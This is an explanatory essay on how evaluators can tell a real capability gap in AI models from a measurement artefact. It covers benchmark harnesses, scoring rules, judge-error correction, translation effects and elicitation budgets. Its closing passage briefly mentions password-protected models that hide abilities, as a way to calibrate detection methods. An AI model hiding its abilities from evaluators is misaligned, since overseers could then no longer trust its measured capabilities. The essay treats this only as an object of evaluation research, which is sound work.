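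The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the role of the harness (the software set-up around a model). GPT-5.6 Sol's harness also kept its reasoning and summarised its history, yet the model scored 38.3%, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The two models played different sets of games, but better memory evidently doesn't solve the games by itself.

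A set-up could still give a model unfair help. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out set-ups made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. OpenAI's two settings meet that standard. In a separate test, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own programs, and the model built a maze solver for one game. That result measures the model together with its tools, and the human testers had no such tools.

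The 100% score is better evidence of whether GPT-6.2 Astra can work out the rules of these games and act on them, because the model couldn't have achieved it without that ability. The adapted set-up behind that score is also closer to the conditions for the human testers, who could remember their earlier moves and ideas without writing them down. The 70.3% score comes from a more restricted set-up and measures both solving the game and deciding which notes to keep. Most or all of the 30-point gap is a measurement artefact if the claim is about solving unfamiliar games, but it may reflect a real weakness in working from brief notes.

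The choice of set-up also affects comparisons between developers. The leading models' best scores are almost at the ceiling, with GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on ARC Prize's *Results* page. The standard set-up still separates the leading models. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives Fable 5.2's score there as 79%, almost nine points above GPT-6.2 Astra's.

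Neither figure measures much beyond performance on the games, which have fixed rules and clear goals. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports user complaints alongside the perfect score.

### FrontierMat and the number of correct options

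*FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 330 multiple-choice problems from materials research. A typical problem describes an experiment but leaves out one of its results, and the model has to pick which statements are true. Of the problems, 98 have one correct option and 232 may have several. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among the general-purpose models, at 53.7% (95% interval 48.9% to 58.4%).

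A reply earns full marks if it contains exactly the right options, half marks if it contains only some of them and no wrong ones, and no marks if it contains any wrong option. The table applies this rule to three replies that Chen and colleagues published. The last column gives the share of the six options that the model classified correctly, a more lenient measure that they don't use.

| Model and problem | Correct options | Model's choice | FrontierMat mark | Options classified correctly |
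|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, copper composite | B, D, E | D | 0.5 | 4 of 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ceramic thermistor | A, B, C | A, B, C, E | 0 | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ceramic thermistor | A, B, C | all six | 0 | 3 of 6 |

GPT-6 Astra classified more options correctly in the thermistor problem than in the composite problem, but got a better mark for the composite. The benchmark's rule favours models that choose few options, and most of the models chose too many. On problems with several correct options, 49% of the general-purpose models' readable wrong answers included every correct option and at least one unsupported one. Claude Opus 5.5 picked 3.03 options on average, compared with 2.33 in the reference answers. The rule is still well justified, because a false prediction can lead a laboratory to spend months on the wrong experiment.

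GPT-6 Astra more often left out correct options, doing so in about 30% of these problems. In the copper problem, it gave no prediction for the missing strength because "none of the proposed numerical comparisons is established". The question in the prompt was which statements "hold", which a careful reader could take to mean the ones the data prove. Asking "Which results do you predict?" instead would test whether the wording caused the omissions. If every omission became a full answer, GPT-6 Astra's score would rise by about 10 points, to 64%, so omissions can't explain most of the shortfall.

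#### Matching the problems

Chen and colleagues asked whether problems are harder when they link different scales, such as the arrangement of fibres and the strength of a finished part. GPT-6 Astra scored 66.3% on these cross-scale problems and 45.5% on the others, but the two sets also differed in ways that may have affected the scores. Cross-scale problems more often had a single correct option, and one group of them came from partner laboratories that had contributed no single-scale problems.

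A made-up example shows how answer format can reverse such a comparison:

| Problems | One correct option | Several correct options | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-scale | 17 of 20 (85%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 41 of 100 (41%) |
| Cross-scale | 45 of 60 (75%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 53 of 100 (53%) |

The model does 10 points worse on cross-scale problems in both formats, but 12 points better overall, because more of them are in the easier format. Matching removes this effect by comparing problems only with others in the same format, and then averaging the differences:

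matched gap = w₁ × (gap for one correct option) + w₂ × (gap for several correct options).

The weights w₁ and w₂ are the shares of cross-scale problems in each format, here 0.6 and 0.4, so the matched gap is −10 points.

Chen and colleagues held format and source fixed when they compared scores on the 265 problems that did not come from the partner laboratories. The five general-purpose models scored 8.7 points lower on cross-scale problems, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.008). Every model scored lower on them, by 4.6 to 11.3 points. This suggests that linking scales is itself difficult for the models. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of format, because the two formats contain different questions. To measure that effect, researchers would have to set the same questions in both formats.

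Some of the hardest problems may have faulty labels. All five models were marked wrong on 129 problems, and on 81 of these at least three gave the same answer. The models may share a plausible misconception, or the study that supplied the label may have been wrong. The benchmark takes its answers from individual studies and can't distinguish these cases.

#### What the extra training changed

The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model, on about two million papers and then on 133,000 examples of questions and tasks. Its score rose from 36.7% to 55.4%, about the same as GPT-6 Astra's, so the original score was not the limit for a model of that size. But the training changed both what the model knew and how it answered questions.

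The score on problems with several correct options rose from 16.1% to 38.3%. The published averages imply a rise from about 85% to 96% on the other problems, so the first group accounts for about five sixths of the overall gain. The training examples included 3,400 items in similar formats, and others with a separate judgement of each option. After training, the model chose all the correct options plus an extra one in only 5% of the problems with several correct options. Some of its gain probably came from learning when to leave an option out.

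The model probably learned some materials science too, since it gained 14.0 points on MatSciBench and 8.6 on MSQA, two other tests in the field. Output limits explain only a small part of its earlier failures. About 7.6% of the original model's replies to problems with several correct options reached the limit, so counting all of those as correct would have closed only a third of the 22-point gap. Training one copy on the question formats alone and another on the scientific papers alone would show how much each contributed.

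### Business cases and complete answers

Business schools teach with cases, which describe a company's situation and ask students what it should do. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, turned 238 cases into a benchmark of 615 questions. They converted each instructor's solution into a checklist averaging about 14 criteria, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which criteria each answer met. They scored the same verdicts both by partial credit, which is the share of criteria met, and by a stricter rule that gives a mark only when an answer meets all of them.

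| Model | Partial credit | Every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.6% | 32.0% |

The answers, checklists and judge were the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the scoring rule. The rule also changes which subjects look difficult. Averaged over the three models in the main comparison, strategy scored higher than accounting with partial credit (89.5% against 83.1%) but lower when an answer had to meet every criterion (41.5% against 45.4%).

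The stricter rule, which requires an answer to meet every criterion, is harder to satisfy when the checklist is long. If a model met each of 14 criteria 88.4% of the time, independently, it would meet all of them on only 18% of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met them all on almost half, so its omissions were concentrated in certain questions. Marking errors also add up. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of the criteria an answer had met, it would mark a perfect answer to a 14-part question as incomplete about a quarter of the time.

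Patel and colleagues conclude that the models lost marks mainly because their answers were incomplete, and rarely because they lacked the knowledge. Of all the criteria, 93.8% were met by at least one of the three main models. The best of the three answers to each question scored 92.8% on average, and only 43 questions had a best score of 70% or less. This is good evidence that models of this kind can meet most of the criteria, but weaker evidence about any single model, because one model's success doesn't show that another could have made the same point. Asking each model to check its own answer for omissions would test more directly whether it could have supplied the missing points.

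The set-up may have caused some of the omissions. The prompt asked for a thorough answer but did not reveal the checklist, and an instructor's solution may include points a good analyst could reasonably omit. The models also had to fit their reasoning and answer into 10,000 tokens, which may have cut some answers short. When partial credit was given, Claude Fable 5 did no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much smaller model. Patel and colleagues suggest that Fable 5's software engineering training doesn't carry over to business analysis. But many of the remaining marks may depend on guessing what the instructor wanted, and a more capable model might be no better at that.

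The model judge also adds some uncertainty. On ten answers that three trained people also graded, its scores averaged 6.4 points higher than theirs and correlated only moderately with them (0.54). Two other model judges put the three main models in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

The checklists have another weakness, which is that they don't penalise false statements about anything they leave out. FrontierMat does the opposite and gives no marks to an answer with one wrong option. Suppose that a question has three correct points, and that any false statement concerns something outside the checklist:

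| Scoring rule | Two correct points, nothing false | Three correct points and a false one |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMat | 0.5 | 0 |
| Business cases, partial credit | 0.67 | 1 |
| Business cases, every criterion | 0 | 1 |

The first answer scores higher than the second under FrontierMat's rule but lower under the other two. A model that includes as many points as it can will tend to score well on the business cases and badly on FrontierMat, even if its knowledge of the two subjects is equal.

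### Is coping with the format an ability?

One could object that a capable model should cope with awkward forms, short memories and unclear instructions, since people have to. ARC Prize takes this view of its standard set-up, arguing that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games from its own notes. On this view, excusing a model whenever the format causes trouble would hide real weaknesses.

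The objection is right that coping with a format can be useful. An agent that works on a project for weeks may lose its earlier reasoning between sessions and need good notes. An analyst who omits one important risk may give bad advice, however good the rest of the report is. In such cases the stricter set-up or scoring rule is closer to the real task, as is penalising a missing tag when other software has to read the reply.

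But the score is then evidence about keeping notes or writing complete reports, and doesn't show that the model can't learn the rules of a game or analyse a company. A comparison with people also has to put them under the same constraints. ARC Prize's human testers did not have to play from notes after forgetting everything else, and a person who had to write out 1,023 Hanoi moves without a mistake might also fail.

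An impossible river crossing is different because no solver can get the actors across. A good solver could still notice this and explain why, which would be a useful ability to test if the scoring program gave marks for the explanation.

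## Tests that separate a capability gap from a measurement artefact

A low score can have several causes at once, and each test below checks for one of them. The tests are ordered roughly from least to most effort. An evaluator who reads fifty wrong answers may find within hours that the answer key is faulty, which could save weeks of work on better prompts.

| Test | Favours a capability gap | Favours a measurement artefact |
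|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a sample of failures | The answers are plainly wrong | Many answers are right or defensible |
| 2. Relabel items and compare with human agreement | The model misses items on which people agree | The model and people disagree on the same items |
| 3. Count refusals and unreadable answers separately | The score stays low among readable answers | Refusals and unreadable answers explain most of the lost marks |
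| 4. Change the format but keep the content | The score is low in every format | The score recovers in another format |
| 5. Supply the missing evidence or context | The model still fails | The model succeeds |
| 6. Match the real base rate | The model makes more errors than people on a realistic sample | The model does as well as people on that sample |
| 7. Give more attempts, better tools or light training | The score barely changes | A little help raises the score sharply |
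| 8. Try an independent test | The same weakness appears | The weakness disappears |

A result in the last column can still matter to anyone who uses the model.

### How much of a score is chance

Before looking for causes, an evaluator needs to check whether a shortfall could be sampling error. The standard error of a score p on N independent items is √(p × (1 − p) / N). For a score of 60% on 100 items, that is 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 2,400 items.

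The formula understates the standard error when items come in groups, such as several questions about the same article. A model that misreads the article may get all of them wrong. If each group has m items and the marks within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ). With 20 articles, five questions on each and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises from 4.9 points to 8.5. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) finds that allowing for groups can more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks.

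Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula gives error bars that are much too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. In an extreme case, when a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, while an exact 95% binomial interval runs from 83% to 100%.

Most of the eight tests run the same items twice under different conditions, which makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 items right with one prompt and 70 with a clearer one. If the two scores came from separate sets of items, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of 6.7 points and could easily be chance. If they came from the same items, only items whose result changed affect the comparison. If 15 items went from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, the standard error is 4.4 points, and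 chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

### Reading failures and checking labels

An evaluator can estimate how many failures are due to errors in the test by reading a random sample of them. If the evaluator reads 50 of 400 failures and finds that 10 have a wrong label or an unclear question, the estimated share is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%. Errors in the test then probably account for between about 45 and 130 of the 400 failures. The evaluator should also sample some successes, because a model can be marked correct for guessing or for matching a wrong label.

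Reading a model's failed answers can also suggest causes, but a plausible cause may be wrong. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) tested how well causes can be inferred from performance, using simulated agents whose true weaknesses were known. Some agents understood that hidden objects still exist but failed because of one specific weakness. A statistical model that compared their results across many tasks was very good at identifying that weakness. It did worst on agents whose behaviour depended on a factor it did not include. Similarly, an evaluator who never considers the answer format as a cause will tend to attribute its effects to something else.

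For the second test, several people relabel the items without seeing the old label or the model's answer. The evaluator then compares how often they agree with the model and how often they agree with one another, as in the study of political texts described earlier. If pairs of people agree on 85% of items on average and the model agrees with each person on 84%, the old score was probably too low. If the model agrees with each person on only 70%, a capability gap is more likely, especially if the extra disagreements are on items where the people were unanimous.

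### Correcting for an imperfect judge

When a model judge does the marking, people can label a small sample of the answers and use it to estimate the judge's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists developed in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad answers that it fails. If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge's pass rate is

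observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 80% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones. If it passes 60% of a model's answers, the true share of good answers is (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or about 73%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 733 are good and 267 are bad. The judge passes about 587 of the good ones and 13 of the bad ones, for a total of 600. Of the 400 answers it fails, about 147 are good.

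The same judge would overstate the score of a very weak model:

| True share of good answers | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% |
| 73% | 60% |
| 100% | 80% |

A perfect model would appear to fail a fifth of the time. Measured differences between models would also shrink by a quarter, so a true difference of 40 points would appear as 30.

The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one, because it depends on estimated error rates. With n answers marked by the judge, and a human-labelled sample of m₁ good and m₀ bad answers, its standard error is approximately

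√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where p is the observed rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. With 1,000 answers and a sample of 100 good and 100 bad ones, the 73% has a margin of about 9 points either way. Having the judge mark unlimited answers would reduce the margin only to about 8 points. Having people label 1,000 good answers instead of 100 would reduce it to 5, because most of the uncertainty is about how many good answers the judge rejects. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a small pilot sample to find out which kind of answer needs more labels.

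Correcting for a judge's errors matters most when the thing being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. Even if no two points were similar, a judge with that specificity would call about 3.2% of the pairs similar. An observed rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of about 8%. The researchers applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, which assumes that the judge's error rates were the same on those pairs as on the labelled ones.

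That assumption can fail when a judge marks several models. Suppose that 70% of model A's answers and 65% of model B's are good. Model A writes confusingly, so the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 70% for its answers and 85% for model B's. The judge passes 58% of A's answers and 60.5% of B's. If the evaluator corrects both scores with the error rates measured on model A, A gets 70% and B gets 76%, which puts B 6 points ahead when A is actually 5 points better.

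In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a reversal of this kind with real models, using biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 when judging those from Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's quality separately for each model it judges, and treating even corrected scores with caution when that quality is low, because the correction divides by it and a value near zero magnifies small errors.

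A good enough judge is still useful, because it can mark far more answers than people can. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's failure rate was below a fixed limit, using data that included hate speech and toxic comments. They combined a small set of human labels with many more from a judge. This detected acceptable models more often than the human labels alone when the judge's error rates were low enough, but less often when the judge was worse.

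A judge model may also agree with people for the wrong reasons. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (*Safer or Luckier?*, 2025) showed eleven judge models, all now old, pairs of replies that differed only in an added apology, and asked which was safer. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic reply almost every time. Judges that agreed more with people were not consistently better at ignoring such features. If most of the safe replies in a human-labelled sample contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will appear accurate. Adding apologies to some of the unsafe replies would reveal this.

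### Refusals, unreadable answers and format

The third test is to sort replies into right, wrong, refused and unreadable. For unreadable replies, Bean and colleagues recommend allowing retries and testing separately whether the model can follow the required format on otherwise easy tasks. The retry prompt should only restate the required format. If the evaluator also lets the model retry wrong answers, the score will rise partly because of the extra guesses.

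Another option is to avoid written answers. The leaderboard that Kearns analysed uses multiple-choice questions and takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so a model can't refuse or return an unreadable answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained only to predict text. It may not reply in the format required by a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, yet it may assign a higher probability to the correct ending of the test's story, which is evidence that it has relevant knowledge.

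In the fourth test, the evaluator keeps the content and changes the presentation, for example by reordering the options, rewording the question or translating it. Scores also vary when nothing important changes, so the evaluator needs a baseline. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of social bias scores in different languages, calls this baseline a noise floor, meaning the difference that the same procedure produces without a change of language. If two runs in English differ by 4 points, a 5-point difference between English and Hindi is weak evidence of a language effect.

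### Items that become harder in one version

A total score can hide large changes in individual items. An item shows differential item functioning if equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, a word problem about cricket scores may be harder for students who have never seen cricket than for other students who are equally good at arithmetic. A lower average for one group isn't enough to show differential item functioning, because the groups may differ in ability.

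Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied the idea to translated benchmarks. Their groups are language versions of the same test, and the test-takers are about 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They tested the models on 250 grade-school maths problems in 11 languages (MGSM) and 400 exam questions in seven (Global MMLU). Their simplest model gives the chance of a correct answer as

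P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly if its ability equals the item's difficulty. If translation makes the item harder by 1 unit on the log-odds scale, the chance falls to 27%.

When every item is harder in Swahili, the models may simply be worse at Swahili. To separate this from changes in particular items, Dhar and colleagues aligned the English and Swahili difficulty scales using the quarter of items whose difficulty rankings changed least across languages. They then tested whether each remaining item was still unexpectedly hard or easy, correcting for the number of tests because some items would otherwise stand out by chance.

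On average, 48.3% of the tested maths items and 31.8% of the exam questions shifted significantly compared with English. In Swahili, the shares were 63% and 69%. The average shift on the maths test was 1.14 units, enough to reduce a 50% chance of success to 24% or raise it to 76%.

Evaluators can use such a shift to choose which items to inspect. It doesn't show whether the translation is faulty, because a correct translation may use a word that the models rarely saw in training. The method also depends on translation leaving the difficulty of the anchors unchanged. If translation made all of them harder by the same amount, the result would look like a general weakness in the language.

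The pattern of shifts can still help separate the two explanations. Suppose a model scores 80% in English and 70% in Hindi. If the whole difference comes from ten items, and bilingual readers find all ten mistranslated, the difference is a measurement artefact. If it is spread evenly over well-translated items, a weakness in Hindi is more likely. Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing the faulty items.

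### Supplying evidence and using realistic samples

The fifth test gives the model what it would otherwise have to find or work out first. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this for models that handle images as well as text. It measures performance on a task without help, with the correct answers to the earlier steps, and with wrong answers to those steps. In this made-up example, two models answer questions that require them to read values from a chart and then do a calculation:

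| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 55% | 55% |
| Chart and correct values | 92% | 58% |
| Chart and wrong values | 20% | 45% |

The models have the same ordinary score, but Model A calculates well and reads charts badly, while Model B does the calculation badly. The last row shows that Model A also relies heavily on the values it is given, even when the chart contradicts them.

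The added information must not contain the final answer, or the test will only show that the model can copy. Interpreting the result also depends on which ability the score is supposed to measure. Model A's low score is an artefact of having to read a chart if the claim is about arithmetic, but it shows a real gap if the claim is about analysing charts. The same distinction applies to the news chatbots, which often failed to find the right page.

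The sixth test is to evaluate the model on material in which the target is as common as it is in practice. This can require a lot of labelling. At the rate in the Twitter study, evaluators would have to label a random sample of about 34,500 tweets to find 100 hateful ones. To estimate precision alone, they need to label only a random sample of the tweets the model flagged. Recall is harder to estimate because they must also look for hateful tweets among those it did not flag.

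As with the tweets, low precision on a realistic sample doesn't by itself show a capability gap, so the evaluator should also test people on the same material.

### More attempts, better tools and light training

The seventh test is whether more elicitation would have raised the score. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, it will usually fail a single attempt but has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20. Bean and colleagues describe a study in which the highest scores came from repeated trials that turned up answers the model was unlikely to give. The model could do the tasks but would seldom have solved them in ordinary use.

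Extra attempts are misleading if guessing can succeed. Someone who guesses at random has a 99.7% chance of getting a four-option question right at least once in 20 attempts. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator should instead take the most common answer. If 100 independent attempts at an open-ended question all fail, the success rate is probably below 3%.

Trying many prompts can also raise a score by chance. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true score of 60%, and an evaluator tests each on a different set of 100 items. The highest score will be about 69% on average. The gain is smaller if all the prompts use the same items, since their results then tend to rise and fall together. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the prompt on practice items and measure its score on new ones.

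Training is the most powerful form of elicitation, but its results are the hardest to interpret because it can teach the model something new. One solution, as with the materials science benchmark, is to train a copy of the model on the answer format alone, using examples from another subject. If a few dozen of these examples close the gap, the model probably already had the ability, but if it needs thousands of examples on the subject itself, it probably lacked the ability.

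### An independent test and the structured capabilities model

A weakness that appears on two tests is more likely to be real, provided the tests don't share a fault. Two hate speech benchmarks that copy labels from the same older dataset provide little more evidence than one. The second test should have different items, labels and scoring, and preferably different creators.

Kearns's structured capabilities model extends this idea to many benchmarks at once. It assumes that a model's size affects a few underlying capabilities and that these, along with measurement error, produce its scores:

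capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

transformed score = sum of (loading × capability) + error.

A loading measures how strongly a test depends on a capability. The scores are transformed to account for guessing and for their levelling off near 100%.

Kearns fitted the structured model to results from 4,395 language models on 19 sets of reasoning problems. An ordinary factor analysis, which looks for common causes without using model size, had produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variation and correlated with size. With the structured model, Kearns instead found three main factors. The first affected simple tasks such as counting objects, the second sarcasm and causal judgement, and the third problems that require keeping track of several changes.

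A structured model could help an evaluator because it predicts what a language model should score on one test from its results on others. If the prediction is 70% and the score is 45%, the test or the skill needs investigation. The structured model can't determine which is responsible, because a faulty answer key and a narrow capability gap would both appear as an unexplained low score.

The predictions are also not clearly better than those of existing methods. Kearns left out each set of problems in turn, fitted the model to the others, and predicted the highest-scoring fifth of results on the omitted set. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the main alternative, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 70% of the improvement came from one set of problems about sequences of events. All the problems were multiple choice, so the results may not apply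 to open-ended work such as tutoring.

### What 445 benchmarks checked

Benchmark designers could run many of these tests before publication. In a review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The review makes eight recommendations, each with a checklist.

| Recommendation | Example of what it involves |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what the benchmark covers and what it leaves out |
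| Measure only that phenomenon | Check how much the answer format affects scores |
| Build a representative dataset | Sample from the full range of tasks |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Compare results on the old and new versions |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some items private |
| Use statistics to compare models | Report the uncertainty of each main score |
| Analyse the errors | Check whether failures come from something other than the target ability |
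| Justify construct validity | Explain why the tasks and scoring fit the claim |

Most of the benchmarks (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) presented evidence of construct validity, and 17.1% selected any of their items at random. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so when a paper reports that one model is 3 points worse than another, readers will often have to work out for themselves whether the difference could be chance.

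These percentages are based on imperfect labels. A second expert checked 46 of the papers, and the chance-corrected agreement between reviewers was only 0.52. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without presenting them at these conferences. Such errors could change the percentages noticeably, but they are unlikely to turn 16% into a majority.

A good benchmark can produce a misleading result if someone runs it on an old model or with a poor set-up. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% report whether reasoning was switched on. The paper proposes a 13-item checklist for reporting such details. It did not rerun the evaluations, so it doesn't show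 how many of the reported failures would disappear with a better model or set-up.

### Whether anyone can show that an ability is missing

Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer on AI, described the main difficulty in a comment about GPT-3: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." After an initial failure, Gwern had usually found a prompt and settings that worked. A correct proof of a new theorem is therefore good evidence that a model can write one, but a failed attempt is inconclusive because another prompt might have worked.

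*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the philosophical account in Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024): a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A failed test shows a lack of capability only if the model was trying, in some suitable sense, and nothing else got in the way. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares this with a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the question.

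Success is weaker evidence than Gwern's sentence suggests, because a model may guess correctly, repeat a memorised answer or succeed once in a hundred attempts. To show a reliable ability, it has to succeed often on new items. A prompt that fixes one failure can cause others. When the computer scientist Ernest Davis tried a version of a prompt that had GPT-3 answer "Yo be real" to nonsensical questions, the model sometimes gave that answer to meaningful questions too, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones.

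The asymmetry leads to a worrying argument:

1. A model has an ability if it would reliably succeed with some suitable set-up.
2. There is no limit to the number of possible set-ups.
3. A failure rules out only the set-up that the evaluator tried.
4. Therefore, no number of failures can show that the model lacks the ability.

If the argument is sound, anyone can dismiss a claimed capability gap by saying that a better prompt might exist. Such a claim would be impossible to test.

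An evaluator can fix the effort in advance and claim only that the model falls short with that much effort. Before the main test, the evaluator records the model, the number of prompts and attempts, the tools, the training budget and the score that would count as success. For example, an evaluator might predict that a model will score below 60% on 400 new items, with three attempts per item and after 20 hours of prompt development on practice items. If the model scores 52%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is about 56%, which supports the prediction. A score of 58% is inconclusive because the limit is about 62%, and a score of 70% means the prediction was wrong.

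The choice of budget is partly arbitrary, and a critic can always ask for more, but most practical decisions already involve a budget. A school needs to know what a tutor can do with the set-up it can afford, and won't benefit from an ability that takes a team of specialists six months to draw out. Someone assessing whether criminals could misuse a model should assume much more effort, because some criminals may be willing to make it.

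The argument also treats evidence as useless if it falls short of proof. Failure can still make an ability less likely, depending on how often the elicitation method would have found it. Researchers can estimate this by trying the method on password-protected models like those in *The Elicitation Game*. If the method finds the ability with probability d when it is present, and the evaluator initially gives it a probability P of being present, then after a failure

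probability that the ability is present = P × (1 − d) / (P × (1 − d) + 1 − P).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular hidden ability. If a method that finds 90% of hidden abilities fails to find this one, the chance falls to 9%. If the method finds only 30% of them, the chance falls to 41%. These figures assume that the method never detects an ability that isn't there, and that it works as well on abilities that ordinary training left hard to reach as on those that researchers hid deliberately. Researchers would need to test the second assumption separately.
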